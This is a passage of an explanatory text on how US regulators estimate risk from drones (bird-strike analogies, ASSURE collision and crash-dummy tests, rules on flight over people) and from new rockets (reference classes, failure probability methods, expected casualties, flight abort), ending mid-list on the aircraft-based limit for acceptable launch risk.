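Some members of the registration task force had argued that birds were the best guide to the risk from drones. Billions of birds share the low altitudes where drones fly, yet they very rarely cause a fatal accident. Dourado and Hammond (2016) used this comparison to estimate the risk in *Do Consumer Drones Endanger the National Airspace*. They worked at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, and were skeptical of the new registration rule.

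Their data came from the FAA's record of wildlife strikes. Since 1990, pilots, airlines and airports had reported more than 160,000 strikes, of which 14,314 were bird strikes that damaged the aircraft. Only 12 of the reported strikes killed anyone. One of the fatal strikes involved an airline, and it was a collision with two deer on a runway.

Dourado and Hammond needed to estimate the chance of a collision and the chance that a collision does harm. To estimate the second, they took strikes since 2009 that involved a single animal and fitted a statistical model relating the animal's weight to the outcome. A 2-kilogram animal damaged the aircraft about 20 percent of the time and injured or killed someone about 0.2 percent of the time.

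For the chance of a collision, they divided the 13,414 strikes reported in 2014 by the time all American birds spend in the air. They assumed 10 billion birds, each flying half the time, or 4,380 hours a year:

13,414 / (10 billion × 4,380) = 3.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ strikes per bird flight hour

Multiplying the two numbers gives one damaging collision in 1.87 million years of continuous flight by a 2-kilogram drone, and one injury or death in 187 million years. Dourado and Hammond concluded that small drones were a negligible risk to aircraft.

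They made a unit error that weakened their own case. They gave the bird strike rate as 3.06 × 10⁻⁵ per 100,000 hours and called it comparable to the task force's general aviation figure of 5 × 10⁻⁵, but the task force's figure was per hour. In the same units, the bird strike rate is about 160,000 times lower.

The estimate has a more serious weakness in its denominator. Most of the 10 billion birds are small, and many spend their lives in woods and gardens far below any aircraft. Including their flying time makes the average strike rate very low. Dourado and Hammond combined that average with the damage done by 2-kilogram animals. Birds that large are a small minority and may meet aircraft much more often per hour of flight. A fair rate for large birds would be the number of strikes involving them divided by the hours they fly.

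They expected the true collision rate for drones to be lower still, because drone pilots understand where aircraft fly, and most drones sit in a closet for months at a time. They acknowledged two limits on the comparison. Drones are made of harder materials than birds and might do more damage. Drones might also start to fly in swarms, but the analysis covered only single birds.

### Simulated collisions

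The FAA had meanwhile paid a group of universities called ASSURE, the Alliance for System Safety of UAS through Research Excellence, to find out how much damage a drone does in a collision. Crashing drones into real jets in every combination would have cost too much, so the researchers built detailed computer models and checked them against laboratory tests of parts and materials. *Weighing the Damages* (Werfelman, 2017) reports that they simulated more than 180 collisions. They crashed a 2.7-pound quadcopter and a 4-pound fixed-wing drone into an airliner resembling a Boeing 737 and a business jet resembling a Learjet. They also simulated collisions with birds of the same two weights.

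The standard impact speed was 250 knots (about 290 miles per hour), for a head-on collision with a jet that is circling before landing. The researchers graded damage on four levels. At level 1 the aircraft has at most a small dent, and at level 2 the skin is badly dented but unbroken. At level 3 the skin breaks. At level 4 the drone gets inside and damages the structure that carries the aircraft's loads. Gomez, Olivares and colleagues (2019), in *UAS Airborne Collision Severity Evaluation*, give these results for the airliner, with the 4-pound drone here being a scaled-up quadcopter:

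| Part of the airliner | 2.7-lb drone | 2.7-lb bird | 4-lb drone | 4-lb bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical tail | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Horizontal tail | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Wing | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Windshield | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

In the simulations, a bird never did more damage than a drone of the same weight. A bird is mostly water and flattens on impact, spreading the force over a wide area, while a drone's motors, battery and camera concentrate it. In laboratory tests, a motor fired at 250 knots went through a 1.6-millimeter aluminum sheet. The lighter drone also did worse damage to the horizontal tail than the heavier bird, so a regulator can't correct for the difference by treating a drone as a slightly larger bird.

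Speed mattered at least as much as material, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. At the lowest landing speeds, neither drone did more than level 2 damage.

The simulations showed how badly a collision would damage an aircraft, but not whether it could still land, which a regulator would want to know. The results in the table also leave out engines, which failed when a US Airways jet hit geese and came down in the Hudson River in 2009. ASSURE's *UAS Airborne Collision Severity Evaluation* describes a separate engine study, which used a generic model of an engine fan and was meant to prepare for work on engines more like those of airliners.

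The ASSURE results and Dourado and Hammond's can both be right, though they are often treated as contradictory. Dourado and Hammond estimated how often collisions happen and how often they do harm, while ASSURE estimated the damage once a collision has happened. If every drone collision damaged the aircraft, instead of one in five, the Dourado and Hammond estimate would rise fivefold, to one damaging collision in about 370,000 years of flight, and drones would still look very safe. Dourado and Hammond's conclusion depended much more on the collision rate, which ASSURE did not study.

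### The first collisions

Dourado and Hammond wrote in March 2016 that no commercial drone or consumer quadcopter had ever hit an aircraft in American airspace. In September 2017, one hit a US Army Black Hawk helicopter near New York. Aviation Today's *ASSURE Quadcopter Wing Impact* (2017) reports that a drone struck the wing of a Beechcraft King Air, a small twin-engine passenger plane, in Canada in October 2017. Werfelman counts these and one other recent collision with a commercial airplane. All three aircraft had minor damage and nobody was hurt.

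An Aviation Safety Network database listed 14 other collisions since 1997. One, in 1997, destroyed a glider and killed two people. Only two others did substantial damage, in 2010 and 2011, before small camera drones became common.

Three collisions with minor damage fit Dourado and Hammond's view that most collisions would do little harm. They also fit the simulations, in which damage depended heavily on speed and on the part of the aircraft hit. But they are hard to reconcile with the estimated collision rate. Dourado and Hammond thought there were probably more than a million drones in the United States. If a million drones each flew 10 hours a year, the bird rate would imply one collision about every 330 years. At 100 hours a year, it would imply one about every 33 years. The Black Hawk collision came 18 months after they published. One accident is far too few to calculate a new rate,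 but it casts serious doubt on a rate that low.

The circumstances suggest why birds were a poor guide to the rate. Federal investigators found that the hobbyist had deliberately flown the drone out of sight and did not know the helicopter was there. Most drone pilots are probably better than birds at avoiding aircraft, as Dourado and Hammond assumed, but the risk comes mainly from a minority who ignore the rules or don't know them, and data on birds don't account for them.

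### Falling drones and missile fragments

The FAA first consulted another advisory committee about flight over people. According to *Micro UAS Aviation Rulemaking Committee Report Released* (2016), the committee recommended four categories of drones based on the risk of injury to people below. The lowest category covered drones of up to 250 grams. The next covered heavier drones with at most a 1 percent chance of seriously injuring someone they hit.

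The FAA kept the idea of categories but expressed the limits as energies. It took these from safety criteria for debris at military missile ranges and from its own rules for commercial space launches. The lower limit was 11 foot-pounds, or about 15 joules. (A foot-pound is the energy needed to lift one pound one foot.) An object with that energy would be unlikely to cause worse than a serious injury, even to a one-year-old child.

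*UAS Ground Collision Severity Evaluation* (Arterburn, Ewing and colleagues, 2016), another ASSURE study, traced the evidence behind the missile criteria. Much of it came from old experiments on live animals and carcasses, which researchers had used to estimate the effects of small fragments on people. The data were valid for objects of up to about 2 pounds, and the objects tested were hard, whereas a drone is mostly plastic and foam.

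To see how much this mattered, the researchers dropped a DJI Phantom 3, a popular camera drone, onto the head of a crash-test dummy. They later repeated the vertical drops with pieces of steel and wood of the same weight at nearly the same speeds.

| Result of vertical drops | Steel | Wood | Phantom 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a moderate or worse head injury | 99% | 99% | under 0.1% |
| Chance of a serious or worse neck injury | 67% | 66% | under 12.5% |
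| Estimated energy needed to fracture the skull | 23 foot-pounds | 23 foot-pounds | 128 to 181 foot-pounds |

The plastic body bent on impact and spread the force over a larger area. The drone also tended to roll off the head unless it hit squarely. In three sideways impacts at the same speed, the load on the head ranged from 25 to 61 times the force of gravity. Arterburn and colleagues considered 128 foot-pounds the limit for avoiding a skull fracture from a Phantom 3. Under the missile criteria, a blow to the head at that energy would have meant almost certain death.

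The dummy registered severe injuries from the steel and wood, in line with the missile data, so its low readings for the drone were probably real. This check was useful because car makers use such dummies to study violent crashes, and the dummy might have missed injuries from a lighter blow. The results still cover only one model of drone and a dummy the size of an average man, and the skull-fracture figures extend a trend line beyond the measured loads. The tests also did not measure cuts from spinning propellers, which need separate safeguards.

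The FAA could have dropped the missile criteria at this point. Instead it kept the energies but changed what they meant. Under the 2021 rule, a drone must not injure a person more severely than a *rigid object* would when transferring 11 or 25 foot-pounds. By the FAA's reading of the ASSURE data, a Phantom 3 can hit someone with 130 foot-pounds and do no more harm than a rigid object with 11. For the higher limit of 25, the figure is 220. The missile data therefore set the standard for acceptable injury, and tests on drones decide which ones meet it. The rule has four categories:

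| Category | Requirement for the drone | Main limit on flying over people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weighs no more than 0.55 pounds | No sustained flight over an outdoor crowd unless the drone broadcasts its identity |
| 2 | Injury below that from a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds | Same as Category 1 |
| 3 | Injury below that from a rigid object transferring 25 foot-pounds | Never over an outdoor crowd; elsewhere, only over a closed site whose occupants have been warned, or without lingering over anyone |
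| 4 | Has an airworthiness certificate, as crewed aircraft do | Same as Category 1, plus any limits in its approved flight manual |

Drones in the first three categories must also have no exposed propellers that would cut skin.

Few of those who commented on the injury limits wanted them unchanged. ASSURE considered them too strict and preferred the injury measures used in car-crash testing. The FAA answered that manufacturers could use those measures to prove compliance, as long as the injury stayed within the limit. New York City asked what a "serious" injury would mean for babies, elderly people and tightly packed crowds. The FAA said its lower limit averaged the risk across the population, so people more fragile than average could still face a higher risk.

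The European Union's aviation regulator wanted a limit of 80 joules, against 34 joules for the FAA's Category 3. The registration task force had associated the same energy, 80 joules, with a 30 percent chance of death. The two figures are not equivalent, because the European limit counts only the energy transferred to the person, and a flexible drone keeps some of its energy. The FAA refused to raise its limit, partly because European drones of that class must also meet design standards for structure and navigation.

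Other critics said the FAA had ignored how often drones fall out of the sky. The FAA had little reliable data on this, and commenters disagreed about whether failures were common or rare. Categories 2 and 3 limit how badly a drone can injure someone it hits, so the FAA could write them without knowing the failure rate. As with the maximum credible accident for reactors, the regulator assumes the accident happens and limits the consequences. This method would not work for a drone so heavy that it would kill anyone it hit.

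### Learning from waivers

Part 107 let an operator apply for a waiver from some of its limits by showing that a particular operation would be safe. This let the FAA gain experience before it changed the rule for everyone. It could choose operators with convincing plans and attach conditions, and a mistake would involve one company instead of the whole country.

Between 2016 and September 2020 the FAA issued 175 waivers to fly small drones over people. The holders had to report any serious injury and any damage above $500 to other people's property, and none reported either. The FAA cited this record when a crop-dusting association objected that there was too little safety data to make such flights routine.

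The record is helpful, but it doesn't show how many flights were made, because the FAA counted waivers, and one waiver can cover a single flight or hundreds. If each holder had flown over people 100 times, there would have been 17,500 flights in all, and by the rule of three, the true injury rate could still be as high as one in about 5,800 flights. At that rate, a million such flights a year under the general rule would cause about 170 injuries. Waiver holders had also persuaded the FAA that they were careful, so their record may be better than that of later pilots. The FAA could have avoided the missing flight counts by requiring every holder to report flights and hours along with accidents.

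Waivers also produced test data. The crash-dummy tests began as part of a case study of a waiver request for the Phantom 3. An applicant who must prove that one operation is safe has a reason to pay for measurements that a regulator can later use in setting rules for everyone.

### Flying beyond the pilot's sight

Part 107 still requires someone to keep the drone in view, so delivery companies and pipeline inspectors have needed waivers or exemptions for longer flights. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a general rule for these flights that would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds. Operators with small fleets and lower-risk work could get a permit after a fairly light review. Larger or riskier operations would need a certificate, and the FAA would examine how the company trains its staff and manages safety.

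The proposal also divides the ground into categories by population density, with stricter conditions where more people live. In 2021 the FAA rejected density limits as unnecessary because its injury limits protected people wherever they were. No drone weighing hundreds of pounds could meet those injury limits, so the FAA now has to control how many people these drones fly over.

The FAA received about 3,100 comments, more than half of them about right of way. Under Part 107, a drone gives way to every other aircraft. Under the proposal, a drone in many areas would have priority over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically, which include some gliders, crop dusters and older light aircraft. Aviation's right-of-way rules were developed for pilots who could see each other and turn. A pilot at low altitude is unlikely to spot a small drone in time, so those rules are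 a poor model for drones unless the drone and the pilot have another way to detect each other. In early December 2026, the White House was still reviewing the final rule.

European regulators consider both dangers together using the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA, which an international group of aviation authorities developed. The operator first scores the risk on the ground, based on the size and speed of the drone and the number of people below, and can lower the score with measures such as a parachute. The operator then scores the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft in the same airspace. Together the scores place the operation on one of six levels, and higher levels require stronger proof that the drone, the crew and the procedures are reliable.

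SORA can assess a flight that fits none of the FAA's categories, and the FAA expected waiver applicants to keep using it. But this kind of assessment takes work. When a commenter on the 2021 rule proposed an equation combining crash probability, speed, height and flight path, the FAA objected that it would have to evaluate every element for every operation. SORA's scores also depend on judgment where there is little data, so a level that looks precise may rest on a rough guess about how often aircraft pass through the airspace.

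### Judging an analog

Regulators can put three questions to any hazard whose data they want to borrow:

1. **Does it cause injury in the same way?** Matching the weight or energy is not enough. A test should compare the old and new hazards side by side, on each part of the target that matters, because they may do equal damage to a windshield and very different damage to a tail. The test also shows whether the borrowed data err toward caution or toward danger.
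2. **Is the exposure the same?** The borrowed rate should come from similar places, heights and speeds, and its denominator should leave out cases that could never have led to an accident. If nobody has counted the use of the new technology, the regulator can make reporting it a condition of early permission.
3. **Do people respond in the same way?** Operators may take more care than the analog suggests, or they may break rules that have no equivalent in the older data. The people at risk may also be unable to see the danger and move. Laboratory tests can't settle this, so the regulator has to watch real operations while they are still few.

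An analog that is a poor guide to one of these questions can still be useful for the others. Wildlife strikes are a reasonable source of evidence on which parts of an aircraft are vulnerable, but a bad source on how often a person will fly a drone into an aircraft.

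## Estimating failures before the first flight: space launch

The FAA can protect people from an orbital rocket by keeping it away from them and estimating how likely it is to fail. It can't make the rocket safe by limiting how hard it hits, as it did with small drones, because an orbital rocket would kill anyone it fell on. The likelihood of failure is hardest to estimate for a new rocket, which has no flights to count, so the FAA uses the results of a set of earlier rockets, called a reference class.

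### From missile ranges to commercial licenses

The methods began with military missiles. At the Cape Canaveral range in Florida and the Vandenberg range in California, Air Force safety officers tracked each launch and could destroy a missile that strayed. In 1984 the Commercial Space Launch Act required private companies to get a launch license from the Department of Transportation, which later delegated licensing to the FAA. The FAA adopted much of the ranges' practice, including a limit on the average number of people a launch may kill or seriously injure. Calculating that average requires a failure probability for every rocket.

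In October 2000 the FAA proposed to assign every new rocket a failure probability of 0.31 for its first 15 flights and 0.10 for the next 15. After that, the company would use the rocket's own record. The rule was easy to apply, and nobody could argue about which earlier rockets were similar. But it ignored who had built the rocket and how its earlier flights had gone. A rocket that failed on all of its first 15 flights would have moved down to 0.10. One that succeeded on its first 14 would still have had to use 0.31 on its next flight, even though the chance of such a record would be only about 1 in 180 if the true failure rate were 0.31.

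### The 2005 method

The FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) called that proposal rigid and offered a more flexible method, developed with the Air Force. The method treats rockets differently depending on whether they have flown at least twice.

For a rocket with fewer than two flights, the estimate comes from vehicles "developed and launched in similar circumstances". The developer's experience turned out to matter a great deal. Among first and second launches worldwide from 1980 to 2002, developers who had never launched successfully had 8 failures in 11 attempts. Experienced developers had 5 in 18. (To count as experienced, a developer needed at least one rocket with a failure probability of 33 percent or less.)

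Because these samples are small, the FAA used the upper end of a 60 percent confidence interval instead of the simple ratios. At that failure probability, a record this good or better would have only a 20 percent chance of occurring. This raises the estimate from 0.28 to about 0.40 for experienced developers and from 0.73 to about 0.86 for newcomers.

After two flights, the rocket's own record takes over, and the estimate is the midpoint of the interval instead of its upper end. With no failures in *n* flights, for example, the upper end is the *p* that solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.2, and the FAA halves it. Part of the resulting table reads:

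| Flights completed | No failures | 1 failure | 2 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

The uncertainty is large. For two failures in eight flights, the interval runs from 0.10 to 0.46. The FAA also accepted a shortcut that gives similar answers by adding two imaginary flights, one of them a failure, to the real record. Eight successes and no failures then give 1/10, or 0.10, and two failures in eight flights give 3/10, or 0.30.

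The FAA could adjust the figure within the interval. For example, a failure that exposed poor quality control might justify a higher figure than the one in the table. The risk also depends on launch conditions. Before the loss of Challenger, seals in the shuttle's boosters had leaked hot gas more often in cold weather, so an average over all earlier flights was a poor guide to the risk of launching on a cold morning.

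Two outside teams reviewed a draft and found the method sound on the whole. One team noted that parts of the method fell short of classical statistical standards, but concluded that there was too little data to meet those standards fully.

The weakest part of the method is the switch after the second flight. The estimate for a newcomer with two successes drops from about 0.86 to 0.28, and an experienced developer with two successes gets the same 0.28. The method stops using everything known about the developer when it has only two flights to replace that information.

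### The current procedure

Today's rule keeps the dividing line at two flights. Under eCFR's *Subpart C—Safety Requirements*, the official online text of the regulations, the failure estimate for a rocket or stage with fewer than two flights must account for similar vehicles. After two or more flights, the estimate must account for all of its own flights "in a statistically valid manner". The rule is in Part 450, which now covers all launch licensing, according to the FAA (2026).

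A draft circular from August 2025, the FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis*, describes one acceptable way to comply. To find similar flights, the company:

1. **Chooses criteria for similarity.** These cover the vehicle (such as its propellants and the maturity of its technology), how thoroughly the developer looks for weaknesses before launch, and the organization's experience and safety program. Developers who plan to learn from early failures have had more of them, so a company that works this way should not compare itself with a traditional government program.
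2. **Divides the flight into phases**, such as the first-stage burn, stage separation and the upper-stage burn.
3. **Scores the earlier flights phase by phase.** If a rocket explodes during the first-stage burn, that phase gets a failure and the later ones get no score at all.
4. **Tests whether the criteria make a real difference** to the failure rate.
5. **Settles the final set**, giving each flight a weight between 0 and 1 according to how similar it is.

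A failure here means a danger to the public, not a failed mission. A satellite that reaches the right orbit but never switches on does not count as a failure. A rocket that loses power and reaches orbit only because its payload was light does count, because it could have fallen to Earth with a heavier one. The company can also score a partial failure. If a fuel leak destroys a booster after landing but could have destroyed it during either of two earlier burns, each burn can count as half a failure and half a success.

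For step 4, the circular gives an example using the first two flights of new rockets by new operators. Of these 67 flights, 19 failed, or 28 percent. The FAA split the flights into three groups by whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the engine was brand new. For each group with *r* failures and *s* successes, it drew a beta distribution with parameters *r* + 0.5 and *s* + 0.5, a curve that shows how plausible each failure rate is given the record. The last column below gives the curve's mean plus or minus one standard deviation.

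| Group | Failures | Flights | Failure rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 14 | 71% | 59–81% |
| Medium | 4 | 27 | 15% | 9–23% |
| Low | 5 | 26 | 19% | 13–28% |

The high group is clearly distinct. The groups labeled low and medium overlap so much that the FAA does not treat them as separate, and the low group failed slightly more often than the medium group. An applicant therefore could not justify an estimate of 15 percent by arguing that its rocket belonged in the medium group. Together, the two groups had 9 failures in 53 flights, or 17 percent.

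### Updating the estimate after each flight

The FAA no longer prefers the 2005 table, because the table leaves out what is known about the vehicle and its operator. The agency now wants companies to keep the similar flights in the calculation and add their own flights, usually by Bayesian updating, which combines an earlier estimate with new results.

In an invented example, a company's reference class contains 20 flights with 4 failures, so its starting estimate is 4/20, or 0.20. Each flight of the new rocket adds one to the number of flights, and each failure adds one to the number of failures. If the company gives the old flights a weight of one quarter, they count as 5 flights with 1 failure. The starting estimate is the same, but the new results move it further.

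| Record of the new rocket | Old flights at full weight | Old flights at quarter weight |
|---|---|---|
| No flights | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 success | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 1 failure | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 10 successes | 0.13 | 0.07 |

A company can drop the similar flights only when its own rocket has flown often enough to show a different failure rate. The FAA also says the estimate should not normally be lower than the rocket's own failure frequency. This rule can't apply literally to a rocket that has failed on its only flight, since its failure frequency is 100 percent, but it stops a company from using others' successes to lower the estimate for a rocket with a long, poor record.

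After each failure, the company checks how many flights have passed since the previous one. It should reconsider its method if that number is below 1 / (1.5 × *P*), where *P* is the failure probability it had predicted. For a prediction of 5 percent, the threshold is 13.3 flights. In the FAA's example, a first stage fails on flights 3 and 40. The gap is 37 flights, so the company doesn't need to reconsider its method.

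This check can prompt a second look at the estimate, but it is a poor test of whether the estimate is right. If the true failure rate is 5 percent, as predicted, the next failure has a 49 percent chance of coming within 13 flights. If the true rate is 10 percent, the chance is only 75 percent.

### What happened on first and second flights

NASA wants good failure estimates because it puts expensive spacecraft and people on new rockets. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, looked at the first two flights of new American rockets since 1980, including only developers with at least five successful launches. Of 151 flights, 15 failed, or about 1 in 10, with a confidence range from 1 in 16 to 1 in 7.

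Engineers had usually predicted far fewer early failures than occurred. They used probabilistic risk assessment, which relies on the same event trees and fault trees as Rasmussen's reactor study. Such an analysis usually describes a mature rocket, after testing and early flights have exposed most of its defects. A first flight can also fail because of design errors, installation mistakes, lapses in quality control and conditions that the designers did not anticipate. Ground crews can test parts separately, but they have few chances to test the whole rocket together, so one systematic error can affect several parts at once. Cross and Vesely found that a rocket can be ten times as likely to fail on its first flight as it is once mature.

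They also used the 15 failures to build an estimate for a particular design, a hypothetical two-stage rocket. Its first stage has three liquid-fuel engines and two solid-fuel motors, and its upper stage has two engines.

| Part | Failures / parts flown | Number on the new rocket | Chance that any of them fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avionics (flight electronics and software) | 2 / 151 | 1 | 1.3% |
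| First-stage liquid engines | 2 / 203 | 3 | 2.9% |
| Solid motors | 1 / 161 | 2 | 1.2% |
| Upper-stage engines | 3 / 148 | 2 | 4.0% |
| Stage separation | 3 / 220 | 1 | 1.4% |
| Release of the fairing (the payload's protective shell) | 3 / 149 | 1 | 2.0% |
| Engine steering | 1 / 512 | 7 | 1.4% |

The chance that at least one part fails is 13.4 percent, or about 1 in 7. This is above the overall average because the rocket has more engines than most. Cross and Vesely lower the estimate to about 9 percent if the solid motors, upper-stage engines and most of the steering have already flown on other rockets, because they credit those parts with five flights' worth of improvement.

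The NASA curve gives an estimated failure probability of about 1 in 14 after one successful flight and 1 in 75 after ten. Ten successes alone could not establish the 1 in 75 figure, because they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26 percent. The FAA's 2005 table gives 1 in 14 after ten successes. The NASA curve falls much faster because it assumes that engineers will find and fix this rocket's defects as quickly as engineers did on earlier rockets. Cross and Vesely warn that a rocket with new technology may also fail in ways no earlier rocket has.

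### Expected casualties

A failure probability does not tell a regulator how dangerous a launch is, because a rocket that fails over empty ocean may hurt nobody. The FAA therefore calculates expected casualties, the average number of people killed or seriously injured per mission. The FAA's *Expected Casualty Calculations for Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Missions* (2000) gives the formula:

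expected casualties = sum over all events of (*P* × *A* × *D*)

*P* is the probability of the event, such as a breakup at a certain point in the flight. *D* is the population density below. *A* is the casualty area, in which the analyst assumes that every unprotected person becomes a casualty. For a piece of debris falling straight down, this area is a circle with the radius of the debris plus one foot for the person. The analyst adds up the areas for all the dangerous pieces.

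In another invented example, a rocket has a failure probability of 0.1, and 2 percent of its failures would drop debris on an inhabited region along its path. The debris has a casualty area of 0.001 square kilometers, and the region has 50 people per square kilometer. The other failures drop debris on empty areas and cause no casualties.

0.1 × 0.02 × 0.001 × 50 = 0.0001

On average, 10,000 such launches would cause one casualty. If the failure probability were 0.02, the expected casualties per launch would be 0.00002, or one casualty in 50,000 launches. The FAA's present limit, whose origin the next section explains, is 0.0001. The first rocket just meets this limit, and the second is well below it.

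Analysts also have to divide the failure probability among the phases of flight, because the danger depends on where the rocket is when it fails. Failures cluster around a few events. In Air Force figures for the Atlas IIAS, a 1990s rocket, the failure probability was 0.8 percent for the five seconds in which the upper-stage engine started and 0.9 percent for the six minutes of burning that followed.

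Some Atlas launches from Florida crossed Africa shortly before reaching orbit. By then the rocket was moving so fast that it would have landed on the continent only if its engines stopped during a period of at most about 8 seconds. The National Academies' *Risk Management Approaches to Safety* used the failure rate for that part of the flight to estimate that debris would hit Africa in at most about 1 in 4,800 launches. Most of that debris would have missed people.

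When the data leave it uncertain how failures divide between stages, the FAA wants the analyst to choose the division that gives the higher estimate of risk to people. Suppose failures are equally likely in the first and second stages, give or take 10 percentage points. Launches from Vandenberg expose more people during the first stage, so the analyst should assign 60 percent of failures to that stage. At Cape Canaveral, where the second stage exposes more people, the analyst should assign 60 percent to the second.

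The National Academies were wary of too much caution of this kind and wanted "the most accurate answer, not the most conservative one". Commanders who know that a calculation contains hidden safety margins may start to ignore results slightly over the limit. That risk is a good reason to state the margins openly, but a weak argument against having them for a first flight, when nobody knows the accurate answer.

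### Who chooses the reference class

The failure probability of 0.1 in the invented example matches NASA's figure for experienced developers. The FAA's earlier figure for the same group, 5 failures in 18 flights, would raise the expected casualties to 0.00028, almost three times the limit. Both figures cover the first two flights of new rockets.

Much of the difference comes from what counts as new. Cross and Vesely included any significant change to an existing model, so they counted nine versions of the Atlas V, which had different numbers of boosters and different fairings but shared most of their parts with a rocket that already worked. The FAA must have used a much narrower definition, since it found only 18 flights that qualified worldwide over more than two decades. For an entirely new design, the FAA's figure is probably the better guide, although the sample is tiny.

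The company proposes its own reference class, and the FAA decides whether to accept it. The company benefits from a low estimate and can choose among many plausible criteria. The statistical test blocks distinctions that make no difference, but it can't stop a company from trying many criteria and submitting the one that gives the lowest estimate. It also has little power when each group contains only a few flights. Possible safeguards include fixing the criteria before looking at the results or having the FAA publish standard classes.

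The data are also uneven, because companies know the details of their own failures but often have only public reports about their competitors'. In its circular, the FAA refers readers to a paper containing a launch database from SpaceX, which launches most American rockets, but notes that it can't verify the accuracy of outside data.

A new design may not fit any reference class. The FAA lets a company use different classes for different phases of flight. For a winged spacecraft, for example, the company can use capsule data for the most intense part of reentry but not for the glide to the runway. If a new technology has no history, the company may use event trees and fault trees. This is a serious weakness, because those methods understated early failures in the past, and the regulator has to rely on them most for new technologies, where their estimates are hardest to check.

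More launches will help only some companies estimate their risk of failure. The law firm Knobbe counts 199 licensed launches in 2025, up from 9 in 2015, but most were flights of SpaceX's Falcon 9. Hundreds of flights by one mature rocket are of limited use in predicting whether a different rocket will fail on its first flight.

### When a changed rocket becomes a new one

Engineers keep changing a rocket after it starts flying, and at some point its old record no longer applies. The FAA gives earlier flights less weight, or excludes them, if the rocket gets a larger stage, a different type of propulsion or a big increase in performance. It counts the change from the first version of the Falcon 9 to version 1.1 as an example. New joints or refined guidance software normally don't affect how it counts earlier flights.

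After a string of successes, a company will want to count an upgraded rocket as the same vehicle, but after several failures it will want to count it as a new one. The FAA limits companies' ability to call a repaired rocket new by treating repairs after an accident as a normal part of a rocket's development. The failure usually stays in the record, though the company may give it less weight if there is good evidence that the repair worked.

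### Controls that work when the estimate is wrong

The missile ranges always supplemented failure probabilities with a way to end a flight. Before a launch, safety staff drew lines on a map around the area where debris was allowed to land, with destruct lines inside them to allow for wind and slow reactions. During the flight, a computer continuously predicted where the rocket would come down if its engines stopped. If that point reached a destruct line, an officer ended the flight by cutting off the fuel or setting off explosives. The officer also ended the flight if the range lost track of the rocket and could no longer confirm that it was on course.

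Flight termination, which current rules call flight abort, limits where a failing rocket can go, whether the chance of failure is 2 percent or 50 percent. The FAA decides when it is necessary using *conditional* expected casualties, the average number of casualties expected if a given failure happens. If no foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 casualties on average, the company does not need an abort system for this purpose. If any would cause more than 0.01, the system must meet the strictest requirements.

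In the invented example, a failure over the inhabited region causes 0.001 × 50 = 0.05 casualties on average. Cutting the failure probability from 0.1 to 0.02 does not change this number. The company would still need the strictest type of abort system unless it could satisfy the FAA with a long record of reliable flights, which a new rocket does not have.

Hazard areas reduce the number of people exposed. The company identifies the land, sea and airspace that must be cleared or controlled during the launch. A small rocket without enough energy to leave a cleared area doesn't endanger the public, even if it is certain to fail. For larger rockets, the estimated failure probability affects the size of the area. The public may not remain on land where a person's chance of death or serious injury would exceed one in a million, and that chance rises with the failure probability.

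Choosing a different trajectory can remove most of the remaining exposure. Vandenberg restricts the direction of orbital launches so that rockets do not cross inhabited land while their main engines are lifting them. In the example, a route that avoided the inhabited region would reduce expected casualties to nearly zero.

An abort system can fail, and destroying a rocket over a town may do more harm than letting it fly on. The eCFR therefore requires companies to include a failed abort in their calculations and forbids abort limits that would increase the total risk. Controls also cost money, so regulators have reason to use the estimates to remove those that achieve little. The National Academies recommended that the Air Force stop using tracking stations on Antigua and Ascension Island for range safety. They found that for an Atlas that had stayed on course as far as Africa, the expected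 casualties for the rest of the flight were only 8 in 100 million. That conclusion relied on the record of a mature rocket and would be much harder to defend for a first flight.

In November 2026 the FAA proposed three changes to these rules. The US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space* described them as part of an effort to streamline licensing. Comments are due by December 9. According to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026), one would let companies switch off the abort system during a phase of flight in which it does little good and switch it on again later. Another covers spacecraft that fall out of orbit uncontrolled. A company could show that the vehicle would break into pieces too small and scattered to injure several people at once, instead of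 calculating conditional casualties.

The third proposal concerns the limit of 0.01 conditional expected casualties for a rocket that leaves its planned path. Some companies had calculated one figure for flights that the system aborts and another for flights that stray outside useful limits. The FAA wants one average for each type of failure. That is simpler, but the average can meet the limit even when a few failures would far exceed it. If 99 percent of such failures caused 0.002 expected casualties each and the other 1 percent caused 0.5, the average would be about 0.007, which is below the limit.

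## Deciding how much risk is acceptable and who bears it

An estimate of expected casualties is only useful if there is a limit to compare it with. The FAA lets a company launch a rocket if the estimate is no higher than 0.0001, or one casualty in 10,000 launches. Defenders of this limit usually compare rockets with airplanes, which already fly over people who never agreed to the risk.

### Missiles and airplanes overhead

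Congress's *Public Law 60* (May 1949) authorized the Air Force to set up a proving ground for long-range missiles, which became the Cape Canaveral range. A House report on the plan, but not the law itself, promised that missiles from the chosen site would be "no more dangerous than conventional airplanes flying overhead". The Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2020) quotes this line but warns against reading too much into it. The line was meant to calm public fears, and it does not bind any agency today.

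Officials kept reassuring people by comparing the risk of launches to that of aircraft flying overhead. In the 1960s the Army fired Pershing missiles from Utah over inhabited country to a range in New Mexico. According to Time, an officer said beforehand that this would be safer than having an airplane overhead. By 1997, Air Force rules required that a launch present no greater risk to the public than conventional aircraft flying over.

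### Turning the comparison into a number

The Range Commanders Council, through which American test ranges agree on common standards, gets from aircraft to a launch limit in five steps:

1. In 2000 the chance that an aircraft accident would kill a given person living within five miles of one of the 100 busiest US airports was about 3 in 100 million a year.
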